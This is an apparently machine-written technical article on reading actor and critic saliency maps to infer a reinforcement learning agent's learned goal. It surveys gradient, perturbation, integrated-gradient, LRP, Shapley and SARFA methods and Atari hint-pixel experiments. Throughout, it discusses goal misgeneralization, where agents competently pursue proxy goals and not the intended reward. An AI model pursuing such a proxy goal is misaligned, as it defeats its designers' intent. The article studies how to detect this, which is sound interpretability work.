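# Saliency maps of policies and value functions as evidence of a reinforcement learning agent's goal

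## Goals, actors, critics and saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture that shows how strongly each part of a neural network's input affects one of the network's outputs. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers, to see which pixels most affected the label a network gave a photograph. They have also used them in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, to work out what goal a trained agent is pursuing. A perfect training score is not enough to identify that goal, because the agent may have learned to seek something that merely coincided with the reward during training. In a new setting where the two no longer coincide, it can pursue that thing and miss the reward.

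How much a saliency map can reveal about an agent's goal depends on which of the agent's outputs it is computed for. Many agents have both a policy, which sets their actions, and a value function, which forecasts their reward.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Often the agent has access to only part of the state. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reserves the word "observation" for this partial information. For an agent that plays a video game, the observation is usually the screen image or the last few frames of it. A saliency map covers only the observation, so it cannot highlight a part of the state that never appears on the screen, even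 if that part matters to the outcome.

Training pushes the agent to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it in the standard way:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the present return, and the same reward two steps ahead adds 0.81. The return therefore rises as the agent gets closer to a reward, even before the agent receives it.

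The agent's policy, π, maps an observation to a probability for each action. Its value function, V, estimates the expected return from the current state if the agent follows that policy. The action-value function, Q, estimates the expected return if the agent takes a particular action first and then follows the policy. The action's advantage, Q − V, measures how much better that action is than the policy's average from the same state.

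Actor-critic training learns a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. Suppose, for the rest of this section, that a robot starts each episode in the middle of a room, facing a wall with two doors, one blue and one red. Going through the blue door earns a reward of 1, going through the red door earns nothing, and either ends the episode. The blue door has always been on the left.

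Early in training, the robot takes each door about equally often, so the critic's estimate at the start of an episode settles near 0.5, ignoring discounting. When the robot goes through the blue door, the return is 1, which is 0.5 more than the critic predicted, and the update makes the actions that led there more probable. When it goes through the red door, the return is 0, which is 0.5 less than predicted, and the update makes those actions less probable. The actor's parameters move along ∇ log π(a|s) · (R − V(s)). The critic's estimate also moves towards the observed returns. After enough episodes, the robot takes the blue door almost every time and the critic predicts a return of 1, so the difference and the resulting updates are close to zero.

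The critic is there to steady the actor's learning. Once training is over the actor can run without it.

In practice, the actor and critic are seldom separate networks. Mnih and colleagues typically used a single network with one output for the policy and one for the value, sharing all earlier layers. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) still describes a shared representation as typical, but uses separate networks itself, arguing that predicting return requires details of the particular environment that hurt a policy's performance on new tasks. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives some evidence for this. It trained six agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of video games from Procgen, a suite with program-generated levels. Agents trained on more levels made larger errors in estimating value but generalised better. The paper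 interprets this as a sign that a shared network that predicts value very accurately has come to rely on accidental correlations. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Garcin, McInroe and colleagues gave the actor and critic separate representations. The actor's tended to specialise in information relevant to choosing actions, and the critic's in value and in how the environment changes.

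We should expect an actor's map and a critic's map to differ, so a difference alone does not indicate a problem. A shared network complicates matters further, because features learned because they help predict reward are also available to the actor, whether or not they help it choose actions.

### The blue door and the left door

The training reward is the signal that training maximises, which in the example is 1 for going through the blue door. The learned goal is the objective that best accounts for what the trained agent does, including outside its training conditions. For the robot, "go through the blue door" and "go through the left door" are both candidates, and the training record is not enough to tell which one it learned.

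If the builders had rewarded the left door instead of the blue one, every episode would have earned the same reward. With the same random seed, every observation, action and parameter update would also have been identical, and training would have produced the same robot. Nothing in the training record depends on which of the two rewards the builders had in mind, and more training in the same room would only add episodes of the same kind.

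Which goal an agent learns depends, according to Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) in *Goal Misgeneralization*, on the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random initial values of its parameters. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to pick up objectives that are easier to learn than the intended one because they rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback.

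Swapping the doors is a behavioural test that can show what the robot has learned when the record cannot. If the robot now goes right, through the blue door, it has learned what the builders wanted, as far as this test can show, though a robot that had learned to avoid the red door would do the same. If it goes briskly left, through the red door, it has learned a proxy goal, which is an objective that coincides with the training reward in training but can differ from it elsewhere. If it spins on the spot or walks into the wall, it has stopped working.

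The red door is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent still acts capably under new conditions but pursues a proxy goal and earns little reward. Langosco and colleagues make "pursues" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, one in which an agent optimises some reward function and one in which a device just executes a fixed rule. The policy has misgeneralized its goal if the agent explanation gives the observed paths a higher probability on average while the reward is low. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable outside small environments. Shah and colleagues use a looser test, whether the behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, but also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting. On their definition, several goals can fit the same behaviour, and the model need not represent a goal internally.

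They also give a real case similar to the robot's. An agent in a simulated 3D world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It navigated obstacles skilfully but accumulated negative reward, even though its observations included its past reward. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability rather than of goal.

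This can happen even when the tie is imperfect. In another of their environments, an agent collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Its training could have distinguished the two goals, since apples earned reward and shields never did. But an agent that overvalued shields did well enough in short episodes that training did not correct the error. Its behaviour in the long episodes fell between what the two goals would each produce alone, so an agent's goal may not be simply one or the other.

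When designers misspecify a reward, the agent does something unwanted and scores well on that reward. The robot at the red door scores nothing, so the reward is not at fault here.

### From classifiers to game players

Saliency maps came from image classification, where researchers used them to answer a simpler question than what an agent's goal is. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman took a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes and ranked the pixels of a given image by how much a small change to each would move the score of one class. The calculation takes a single backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues credit a similar technique to Baehrens and others (2010). A month earlier, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) had described a different approach, which covers portions of an image and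 records how the classifier's output changes.

For a classifier, one can check such a map against the photograph. Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into boxes around the predicted objects and entered them in a public localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system, unlike theirs, had trained on object locations. The maps clearly contained information about where the object was, but they were patchy, and the researchers warn that a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

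Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to agents. Their network resembled an actor-critic in that it split into two branches after its shared early layers. One branch estimated the value of the state and the other the advantage of each action, and the agent needed only the advantage branch to choose what to do. They made a map for each branch in Enduro, an Atari racing game. The value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map was nearly empty when the road was clear and lit up when a car was immediately in front. They illustrate this with only two frames of one game, which is weak evidence about the agent but enough to show that value and action can depend on different parts of one image.

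Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, made maps for deep Q-networks, which estimate Q for every action and take the action with the highest estimate. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that each output of such a network contains both the value of the state and the value of the action, so a map of that output is ambiguous between the two. An actor-critic agent separates them more cleanly.

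### What a map can answer

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) uses saliency maps to show which parts of an actor-critic agent's observation change the action the policy selects, and which parts change the return the critic predicts. Either kind of map would help a researcher investigate the agent's goal, but neither directly shows what that goal is.

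If a saliency map of the trained robot's actor (its policy) highlights the blue door, it still doesn't show whether the robot's goal is the blue door or the left door, which is the question the map was meant to settle. The blue door is on the left in every training image, and "left" has no pixels of its own. A robot that goes for whichever door is on the left has to locate that door, and may well use the same patch of the image to do so.

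Even when the objects in an image are well separated, a bright patch doesn't show what role the object plays. The actor may depend on an object because the agent is heading for it, avoiding it or steering by it. The early maps make these roles harder to tell apart because they show only the size of an effect, not its direction. Zahavy and colleagues found an example in Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and shoots at sharks and enemy submarines. In one frame, the agent was shooting at a diver that stood out clearly on the saliency map. The map alone was consistent with the agent having learned to rescue divers. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that it had not, based on its play and on its value estimates, which did not rise when a diver was available or already on board.

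The critic's map has a different weakness, because it marks anything that helps forecast reward, including things not worth pursuing, such as the score display in Enduro. An agent can use the display to forecast reward without trying to change the display. Zahavy and colleagues also found score pixels in their maps and took them as support for the claim that their networks based value estimates on the displayed score. They suggested training an agent without those pixels to investigate further. The critic also does not choose the agent's actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic of one agent, trained on the game CoinRun, had learned different proxies, so even a correct account of what a critic values may not predict where the agent will go.

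A saliency map also describes only one observation and the effect of altering it slightly, while a claim about a learned goal covers situations the agent has not met, including those where the whole arrangement differs, such as the room with its doors swapped. The map may suggest which swap to try, but someone still has to make the swap and observe what the agent does.

How serious this is depends partly on how a goal is defined. If a goal is only the best summary of behaviour, as Shah and colleagues define it, then no picture of the network can outweigh what the robot does at the swapped doors. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a stronger definition, in which the network represents goals internally, and extends it to policies that do no explicit planning. If agents have such goals, researchers could in principle find them by looking inside the network.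 But a saliency map has to be computed for a chosen output or internal feature, and an actor-critic network outputs only action probabilities and one estimate of future reward. It has no output for "blue door", whereas the photograph classifiers had an output for each class.

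## How saliency is computed for an actor and a critic

To make a saliency map, a researcher needs a trained network, one input, and one number that the network computes from that input. For the critic, the number is V(s), the estimated return. The actor computes a number for every action, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Here zₐ is the logit of action a, and the sum is over all actions. A map of the actor therefore has to be a map of one action's logit or probability, or of some total over all actions.

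It helps to have a critic small enough to check by hand. Suppose that in a platform game a coin stands next to a wall at the end of every level. Let c be 1 when the coin is visible and 0 when it isn't, and let w do the same for the wall. The critic computes

V = 0.5 + 0.4(c + w − cw)

V is 0.5 when neither the coin nor the wall is in view, and 0.9 when either or both are. On a frame that shows both, a saliency map should assign some credit for the extra 0.4, but the methods differ in where they assign it.

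### Gradients

Gradient saliency is the derivative of the chosen output with respect to each pixel xᵢ:

critic: Gᵢ = ∂V/∂xᵢ
actor: Gᵢ = ∂zₐ/∂xᵢ

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains gradient saliency as a linear approximation. For images close to the actual frame, the network's output is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, and the gradient gives the weights. The method removes nothing from the image, so it needs no baseline, which is a value that replaces a removed feature. One forward and one backward pass compute the weights of all the pixels for one output.

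The signs of the weights are hard to use. A positive weight means that brightening the pixel would raise the output, so a light coin on a dark background and a dark coin on a light one could get opposite signs even if the critic values both equally. In *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, Sobh and Darwish (2018) took absolute values for both the policy and the value function of an agent that plays scenes from the shooting game Doom. In a room with one monster, the maps were bright around the monster but didn't show whether the monster raised or lowered the output.

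Several researchers have used a variant called Grad-CAM on agents, as Saulières reports. It works on the feature maps of a convolutional layer, which are grids recording where each of the layer's filters responded. Grad-CAM weights each feature map Aᵏ by its average gradient αₖ, adds them up and keeps only what is positive:

max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The picture is coarser than a pixel map, and features that lower the output disappear from it.

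In the toy critic, ∂V/∂c = 0.4(1 − w). The wall is visible, so w = 1 and the coin's gradient is 0. The same calculation gives a gradient of 0 for the wall. A gradient map of this critic is therefore blank over the coin and the wall, even though they are the only two things the critic uses.

Greydanus and colleagues object to gradients for a different reason. A gradient may describe a change to the image that could never occur in the game, and following it usually leads away from realistic frames. They wanted to measure the effect of a change that makes visual sense.

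### Blurring a patch or masking an object

Their method blurs a small patch of the current frame I, runs the network again and records how much the outputs moved. The altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen pixel and fades with distance, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The saliency of the patch is then

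actor: S_π = ½‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²
critic: S_V = ½(V(I) − V(I′))²

The double bars mean squaring the change in each logit and adding the results. "Removing" a ball here means blurring it, so that the frame carries less information about the ball's exact position. Greydanus and colleagues preferred this to covering the patch with a grey square because a square adds new colours and edges that a network may respond to.

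An 80-by-80 frame has 6,400 pixels, so blurring around each one would take 6,400 passes. The researchers blurred around every fifth pixel in each direction, which took 256 passes, and enlarged the result. Because their network outputs both a policy and a value, the same passes produce both maps. Squaring the change in output removes its sign and exaggerates contrast, because a change twice as large counts four times as much.

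Iyer and colleagues remove whole objects. Their program finds each object by sliding a small template picture across the screen, paints the object over with the background colour, and takes the difference

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

where s₀ is the frame without the object. For an actor-critic agent, the matching quantities are V(s) − V(s₀) and zₐ(s) − zₐ(s₀). The sign survives, and Iyer and colleagues call an object with a positive w "good" and one with a negative w "bad". These are labels for a forecast, though, so a score display can come out as good just as a coin can. Iyer and colleagues put the cost at two forward passes per object, although the output for the untouched frame only has to be computed once.

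Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that blurring and masking, like gradients, alter the pixels without altering the game state that produced them. The resulting image may be one the game could never produce, and training did not determine how the network should respond to it.

### When two features do the same job

Masking either the coin or the wall in the toy critic leaves the other object in place, so V stays at 0.9. Both objects get a saliency of 0, as they did from the gradient.

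This happens because the objects are redundant. Either one is enough to raise V to 0.9, so neither is necessary while the other is there. Removing one feature at a time measures only whether that feature is necessary, given everything else on the screen. The gradient measures the same thing for a very small removal, because the term −cw cancels the coin's contribution exactly when the wall is present. A blur wide enough to wipe out both objects would lower V to 0.5 and score ½ × 0.4² = 0.08, so whether the objects show up can depend on the size of the patch.

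This weakness matters when looking for a learned goal, because a network trained on frames where two things always appear together can learn to use either or both. A saliency map that is blank over the coin is then weak evidence that the critic ignores coins.

Information can also be redundant across frames. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent to play the tennis-like game Pong, and it beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time. While the ball was approaching, the agent's saliency map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent, and had overfitted to that opponent. That may be right, but the agent had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one frame to the next, and they blurred only the current frame. If the network could still infer the ball's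 position from earlier frames, blurring the ball would have little effect on its output, whether or not the agent was tracking the ball.

### Following the output back from a baseline or through the layers

Integrated gradients avoids the toy critic's blank map by collecting gradients on the way to the frame as well as at the frame itself. It starts from a baseline input x′, moves to the actual input x in a straight line, and adds up the gradients it meets:

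IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is V for the critic and zₐ for the actor, and α is the fraction of the path covered. If the baseline has neither object in view, c and w both equal α along the path, so the coin's gradient is 0.4(1 − α). This falls steadily from 0.4 to 0 and averages 0.2, so the coin gets 0.2. The wall also gets 0.2. The two add up to 0.4, the difference between V at the frame and V at the baseline. Integrated gradients attributions always add up to this difference, and they keep their sign.

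The attributions depend on the baseline as much as on the network. If the baseline is instead a frame with the wall but no coin, both objects get 0, because V is 0.9 at both ends of the path. A black screen is a common baseline for images, but any pixel that is already black in the frame then gets 0 whatever its role, since xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0. In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a few dozen points or more, with a backward pass at each. The path can run between activations of a hidden layer instead of between images.

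Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no path. It starts with the output and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. In the basic rule, a unit j receives from each unit k in the next layer a share in proportion to what it contributed to k:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

where a is a unit's activation, w is the weight of a connection and R is relevance. The starting value is V for the critic and zₐ for the actor. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the network's constant terms absorb.

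Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose LRP as their main method. They say that it typically gives sharper maps than gradients do and costs less than perturbation, which needs many forward passes per frame. No feature is removed, and there is no baseline to choose. There is, however, a rule to choose, and that can matter just as much. One way to build the toy critic out of simple units is

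V = 0.5 + 0.4·max(0, c + w) − 0.4·max(0, c + w − 1)

On the frame with both objects, the positive unit passes 0.4 back to the coin and the negative unit passes back −0.4, so under the basic rule the coin ends up with 0, and so does the wall. Some versions of LRP discard negative contributions, so they would credit both objects but could not show that anything lowered the output. Beylier and colleagues specify the LRP rules separately for each case study.

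### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. To apply his solution to a network, one treats the features as the players and the output as the payoff. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|!(n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where n is the number of features, C runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. The formula is easier to grasp as a procedure. Reveal the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when feature i appears, and average over all the orders.

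In the toy critic, the coin and the wall can be added in two orders. The coin raises V from 0.5 to 0.9 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.2. The wall's average is also 0.2. Here too, a feature that lowers the output gets a negative share.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole. Features that always make the same difference get equal shares, and a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing. A feature's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each.

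None of the conditions determines what v(C) should be, and a trained network has no setting for "coin unknown". Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, fill the gap by averaging over the states that the agent visits under its own policy, restricted to those that match the known features:

critic: V_C(s) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s_C) V(s′)
actor: π_C(a|s) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s_C) π(a|s′)

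This is the conditional version. The marginal version draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, ignoring the known ones, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a coin floating where there is no wall. However, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that the marginal version, unlike the conditional one, is guaranteed to assign 0 to any feature the network never uses.

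For questions about goals, this difference is large. Suppose that half of all frames show both the coin and the wall, and the other half show neither. Now swap the toy critic for one that never looks at the coin:

V = 0.5 + 0.4w

| Critic | Version | Coin | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses either object | conditional | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Uses either object | marginal | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Uses only the wall | conditional | 0.1 | 0.1 |
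| Uses only the wall | marginal | 0 | 0.2 |

In the conditional version, learning that the coin is there reveals that the wall is there too, so the coin earns credit from a critic that is blind to it. The two critics get identical scores. The marginal version separates them, but only by showing the network frames that never occurred in training. There seems to be no way round this: if two features always appear together, realistic frames cannot reveal which one the network uses. (The shares are 0.1 here and not 0.2 because the starting point is now the average frame, with V = 0.7, instead of an empty one.)

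Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. The 16 squares of a small Minesweeper board give 65,536 sets, and the 256 patches that Greydanus and colleagues blurred give more than any computer could go through. Sampling the sets or treating groups of features as single players reduces the computation, but the conditional version still requires an estimate of which states go with which partial observations. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses how to approximate these values.

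### Behaviour, predictions and performance

The 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues also makes a point that applies to every method above. Attributing the critic's output explains a prediction, and it explains it on the assumption that the agent will go on acting with all its features available. If hiding a feature would make the agent act differently and do worse, the critic's map can miss that entirely. Their 2025 paper accordingly separates the agent's behaviour, its outcomes and the predictions of those outcomes. For outcomes, which the earlier paper calls performance, they define

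v(C) = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ₊₁ | s₀ = s]

where the agent acts on π_C whenever it is in state s and on its usual policy everywhere else. This is the expected return if the agent had to choose its action in s with only the features in C to go on.

They show how much these can differ in tiny worlds where they can compute everything exactly. In one, an agent on a grid should go north from every square. Each move subtracts 1 from the total reward and reaching the goal adds 10, so going north is worth 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. If the agent doesn't know its coordinates, the estimate is the average, 8.5. Knowing that it is in the lower row changes the estimate to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets −0.5 in the map of the action-value. The coordinate gets 0 for performance, because the agent goes north whether or not it knows the coordinate.

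Noughts and crosses gives the opposite case. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays well always draws, so its value function is 0 in every position and its value saliency map is 0 on all nine squares. Yet in the position analysed, the marks that matter most to the result are two of the opponent's, which show where the agent has to block. If they were hidden, the agent might play elsewhere and lose.

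An actor's map also doesn't establish what matters for performance. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent at a junction where the left and right roads are equally short. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't, so the sign determines the turn but has no effect on how soon the agent arrives.

A related example in the 2025 paper gives the sign two features, a direction and a distance, and compares two vehicles that both turn right on reading it. Agent A uses only the direction, while agent B turns right if it sees either feature. Each agent picks a turn at random if it can't see any feature it uses. For the probability of turning right, A's direction scores 0.5 and its distance 0, while B's features score 0.25 each. The two agents behave identically when the whole sign is visible. Their scores differ only because the example specifies what each would do if one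 feature were hidden, which has to be assumed or tested for a real network.

Performance can also be attributed to parts of the input by blacking them out. Sobh and Darwish's Doom agent receives a coarse view of the whole screen and a sharp view of the centre. They set its score in the shooting task to 100% with both views and 0 with neither. It scored 60.6% with only the coarse view and 41.7% with only the centre. They did not compute Shapley values, but their figures are enough to do so. The coarse view adds 60.6 points if it comes first and 58.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, about 59, and the centre's is about 41. The order hardly matters, so the two views contribute almost independently in this task, unlike the coin and the wall.

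Performance here means return under the training reward. This is the wrong measure for an agent with a proxy goal, because the object it is pursuing may add nothing to that return or even reduce it. However, the formula doesn't require r to be the training reward, so one could instead use a reward defined by a candidate goal.

### Why the two maps can differ on one frame

The north-going agent illustrates why an actor's saliency map and a critic's need not agree. A feature can make the situation better or worse without changing which action is best. If it adds the same amount to the action-value of every action, V rises by that amount, while each action's advantage, Q − V, stays the same. The feature therefore changes the critic's output but need not change the output of a well-trained actor.

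The actor's and critic's maps can also change at different times. In Greydanus and colleagues' maps of the shooting game Space Invaders, the actor's map highlights a particular alien while the critic's map still highlights one that the agent has just destroyed. The critic's map moves to the new target around the time of the shot, when the reward is close.

Greydanus and colleagues compute actor saliency from changes in the logits, although action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a patch lowers every logit equally, the policy doesn't change, but S_π is still positive. For example, with two actions whose logits both fall by 0.4, S_π is ½(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.16. They used logits because the maps were sharper than with probabilities, but some of the brightness in such a map may have nothing to do with the choice of action.

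*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA, a method designed to remove effects of this kind. The paper's example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it sharply worsens White's prospects whatever the move, so a map based on V or on Q(s, a) marks it as important. SARFA scores a feature's importance to one chosen action, â. It has no version for the critic, because V doesn't give separate values for different actions.

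SARFA first turns the action-values into relative ones with a softmax, and measures how much removing the feature lowers the share of the chosen action:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))
Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Here s′ is the state without the feature. Puri and colleagues call this part specificity. For the other part, relevance, they take a softmax over the remaining actions only, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the results with and without the feature. D is 0 if the remaining actions keep their relative standing and grows as they are reshuffled. The score combines the two by a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

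K = 1 / (1 + D)
S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose three actions have values 2, 1 and 0, and the agent takes the best one, whose share is 0.67. If removing a feature lowers all three values by 1, the shares don't change and S = 0, as with the white queen. If removal lowers only the chosen action's value to 1, its share drops to 0.42, D is 0 and S = 0.39. If removal instead raises the worst action's value from 0 to 2, the chosen action's share also drops to 0.42, but the other two actions swap relative shares, so D is 0.46 and S = 0.36. The relevance term makes only a small correction in this example because the harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two parts, which here is Δp.

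The correction may not always be desirable, because an obstacle that rules out the alternatives can be a good reason for what an agent does. Puri and colleagues apply the correction to a black pawn whose removal would make a different bishop move attractive, and they count the pawn as irrelevant to the move Stockfish played. But a researcher who wants to know why a robot went right may care a lot about what was blocking the left.

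SARFA's scores lie between 0 and 1, so a feature that discourages the chosen action cannot get a negative score. The method needs one evaluation per feature removed, and what counts as removal depends on the perturbation used, such as taking a piece off the board in chess or blurring in Atari games. To evaluate the maps, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's scores matched the markings better than those of the two older perturbation methods. This shows that the maps pick out what matters in the position, but a piece can matter to the tactic without the network having relied on it.

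### Attention maps, and how the methods compare

Attention-based maps instead come from a module that the designer builds into the agent. The module gives every region of the image a weight, usually non-negative, and passes on the regions in proportion to their weights, which the map displays. Producing the map takes no extra computation once the agent is running, but an agent trained without the module cannot have one. If the module sits before the network splits into actor and critic, both share a single map. The weights record how much of each region was passed on, but not how it affected the output. An agent could compute the same V whether it attended to the coin and the wall equally or only to the wall.

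Of the 32 works on saliency maps for reinforcement learning in Saulières's survey, 15 use attention, 10 use perturbation and 7 use gradients. A further 13 use SHAP, a software package that approximates Shapley values. Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier work for applying SHAP to a policy or value function without working out what the resulting numbers mean, and for treating the features as independent.

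| Method | Stand-in for a missing feature | Sign | Cost per frame | Coin and wall in the toy critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | kept, often dropped | one backward pass | 0 and 0 |
| Blurred patch | smeared surroundings | lost | one pass per patch | 0 and 0 |
| Object masking | background colour | kept | one or two passes per object | 0 and 0 |
| SARFA | as in the perturbation used | no negative scores | one pass per feature | not defined for V |
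| Integrated gradients | chosen baseline | kept | dozens of backward passes | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| LRP | none, but a choice of rule | depends on the rule | one backward pass | 0 and 0 (basic rule) |
| Shapley values | baseline or average over other states | kept | doubles with each feature | 0.2 and 0.2 (both absent as baseline) |

Researchers rarely compare the methods. Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that deal directly with explaining reinforcement learning, only 55 compare the quality of their method's explanations with another's. He mentions a 2024 benchmark that scores feature-importance methods on fidelity, stability and computing time. Comparison is fundamentally difficult because, as Beylier and colleagues say, saliency maps have no ground truth, meaning that nobody has the correct map of a trained agent to check the others against.

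To address this, they rely less on any single map. They compute maps for the same set of frames throughout training, so any change in the maps must come from the network and not from the objects' size, colour or edges, which can distort a map. They also add up the saliency within each object and repeat their main results with gradient, smoothed-gradient and perturbation maps.

Repeating a result with several methods helps catch errors specific to one formula, but it won't reveal a weakness that all the formulas share. For the toy critic, a gradient map, a narrow blur and an object mask would all indicate that neither the coin nor the wall matters, even though hiding both at once would change the critic's value estimate.

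## Atari agents trained with a planted cue

Researchers can test saliency maps without a correct map for comparison by planting a cue on the screen, training an agent to use it, and checking whether the map highlights the cue. Greydanus and colleagues did this in three Atari games, as part of a larger study in which they also used the maps to work out the strategies of agents trained without a cue.

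### Agents without a cue

Greydanus and colleagues trained actor-critic agents on six games. The agents beat human baselines in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders after 40 million frames of training, but never did in Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite or Enduro. The researchers overlaid the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red on videos of play, and interpreted them by eye.

The Pong agent often won with a "kill shot" that its opponent could not return. The researchers concluded from the saliency maps that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent, because its paddle was bright and the approaching ball was dark. From the plain video, they had thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. Once the shot was on its way, only the ball was bright on the maps. The researchers also shrank the values in the agent's recurrent memory by 1%, which changed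 the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. That fits an agent that tracks the ball partly from memory, though they caution that any disturbance might matter most at that moment.

In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the brick wall so that the ball bounces above it and scores quickly. The critic's map was almost dark at first, although the researchers had expected the site of the tunnel to stand out from early in the game. Twenty frames later, the map lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. The researchers describe this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". But the critic's map could look the same if the agent opened tunnels by accident and the critic had only learned that tunnels lead to high scores. Atrey, Clary and Jensen later tested claims of this kind experimentally.

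The researchers saved a copy of each agent every ten million training frames and made saliency maps for all the copies on the same game frames. In Breakout, the actor's map gradually settled on the ball and paddle, while the critic's highlighted the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes. Half-trained Space Invaders agents fired without aiming, and their maps centred on the shield in front of the ship. Saulières describes later work which found that agents' maps grew more similar to where people look as learning progressed.

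The weak agents' maps provided possible reasons for their poor play. In Enduro, the actor's map was bright over the distant mountains and dark over a car that the agent needed to avoid. In Ms. Pac-Man, several agents' maps highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward function, and they noticed that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero. The agent still loses a life when caught, and with it future reward, but it has to learn that indirectly. This reading is probably the most useful because it led to a fact about the reward that anyone can check. The researchers did not report retraining the agent with a penalty for being caught, which would have tested the explanation.

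### Hint pixels

To plant the cue, the researchers ran a strong "expert" agent alongside the game. At every frame, they encoded the expert's most probable action in a group of pixels at the top of the screen. Each action had its own position in the group, and only the position for the expert's choice was lit.

They then used supervised learning, not reward, to train "overfit" agents to predict the expert's policy from frames with these hints. They trained control agents the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels. An overfit agent could therefore copy the expert from the hint alone, whereas a control agent had to use the ball, the paddle or the aliens.

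Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, which isn't surprising because both copied the same expert. The hint also stays correct however the game goes, because the expert supplies a new one for each frame the agent reaches.

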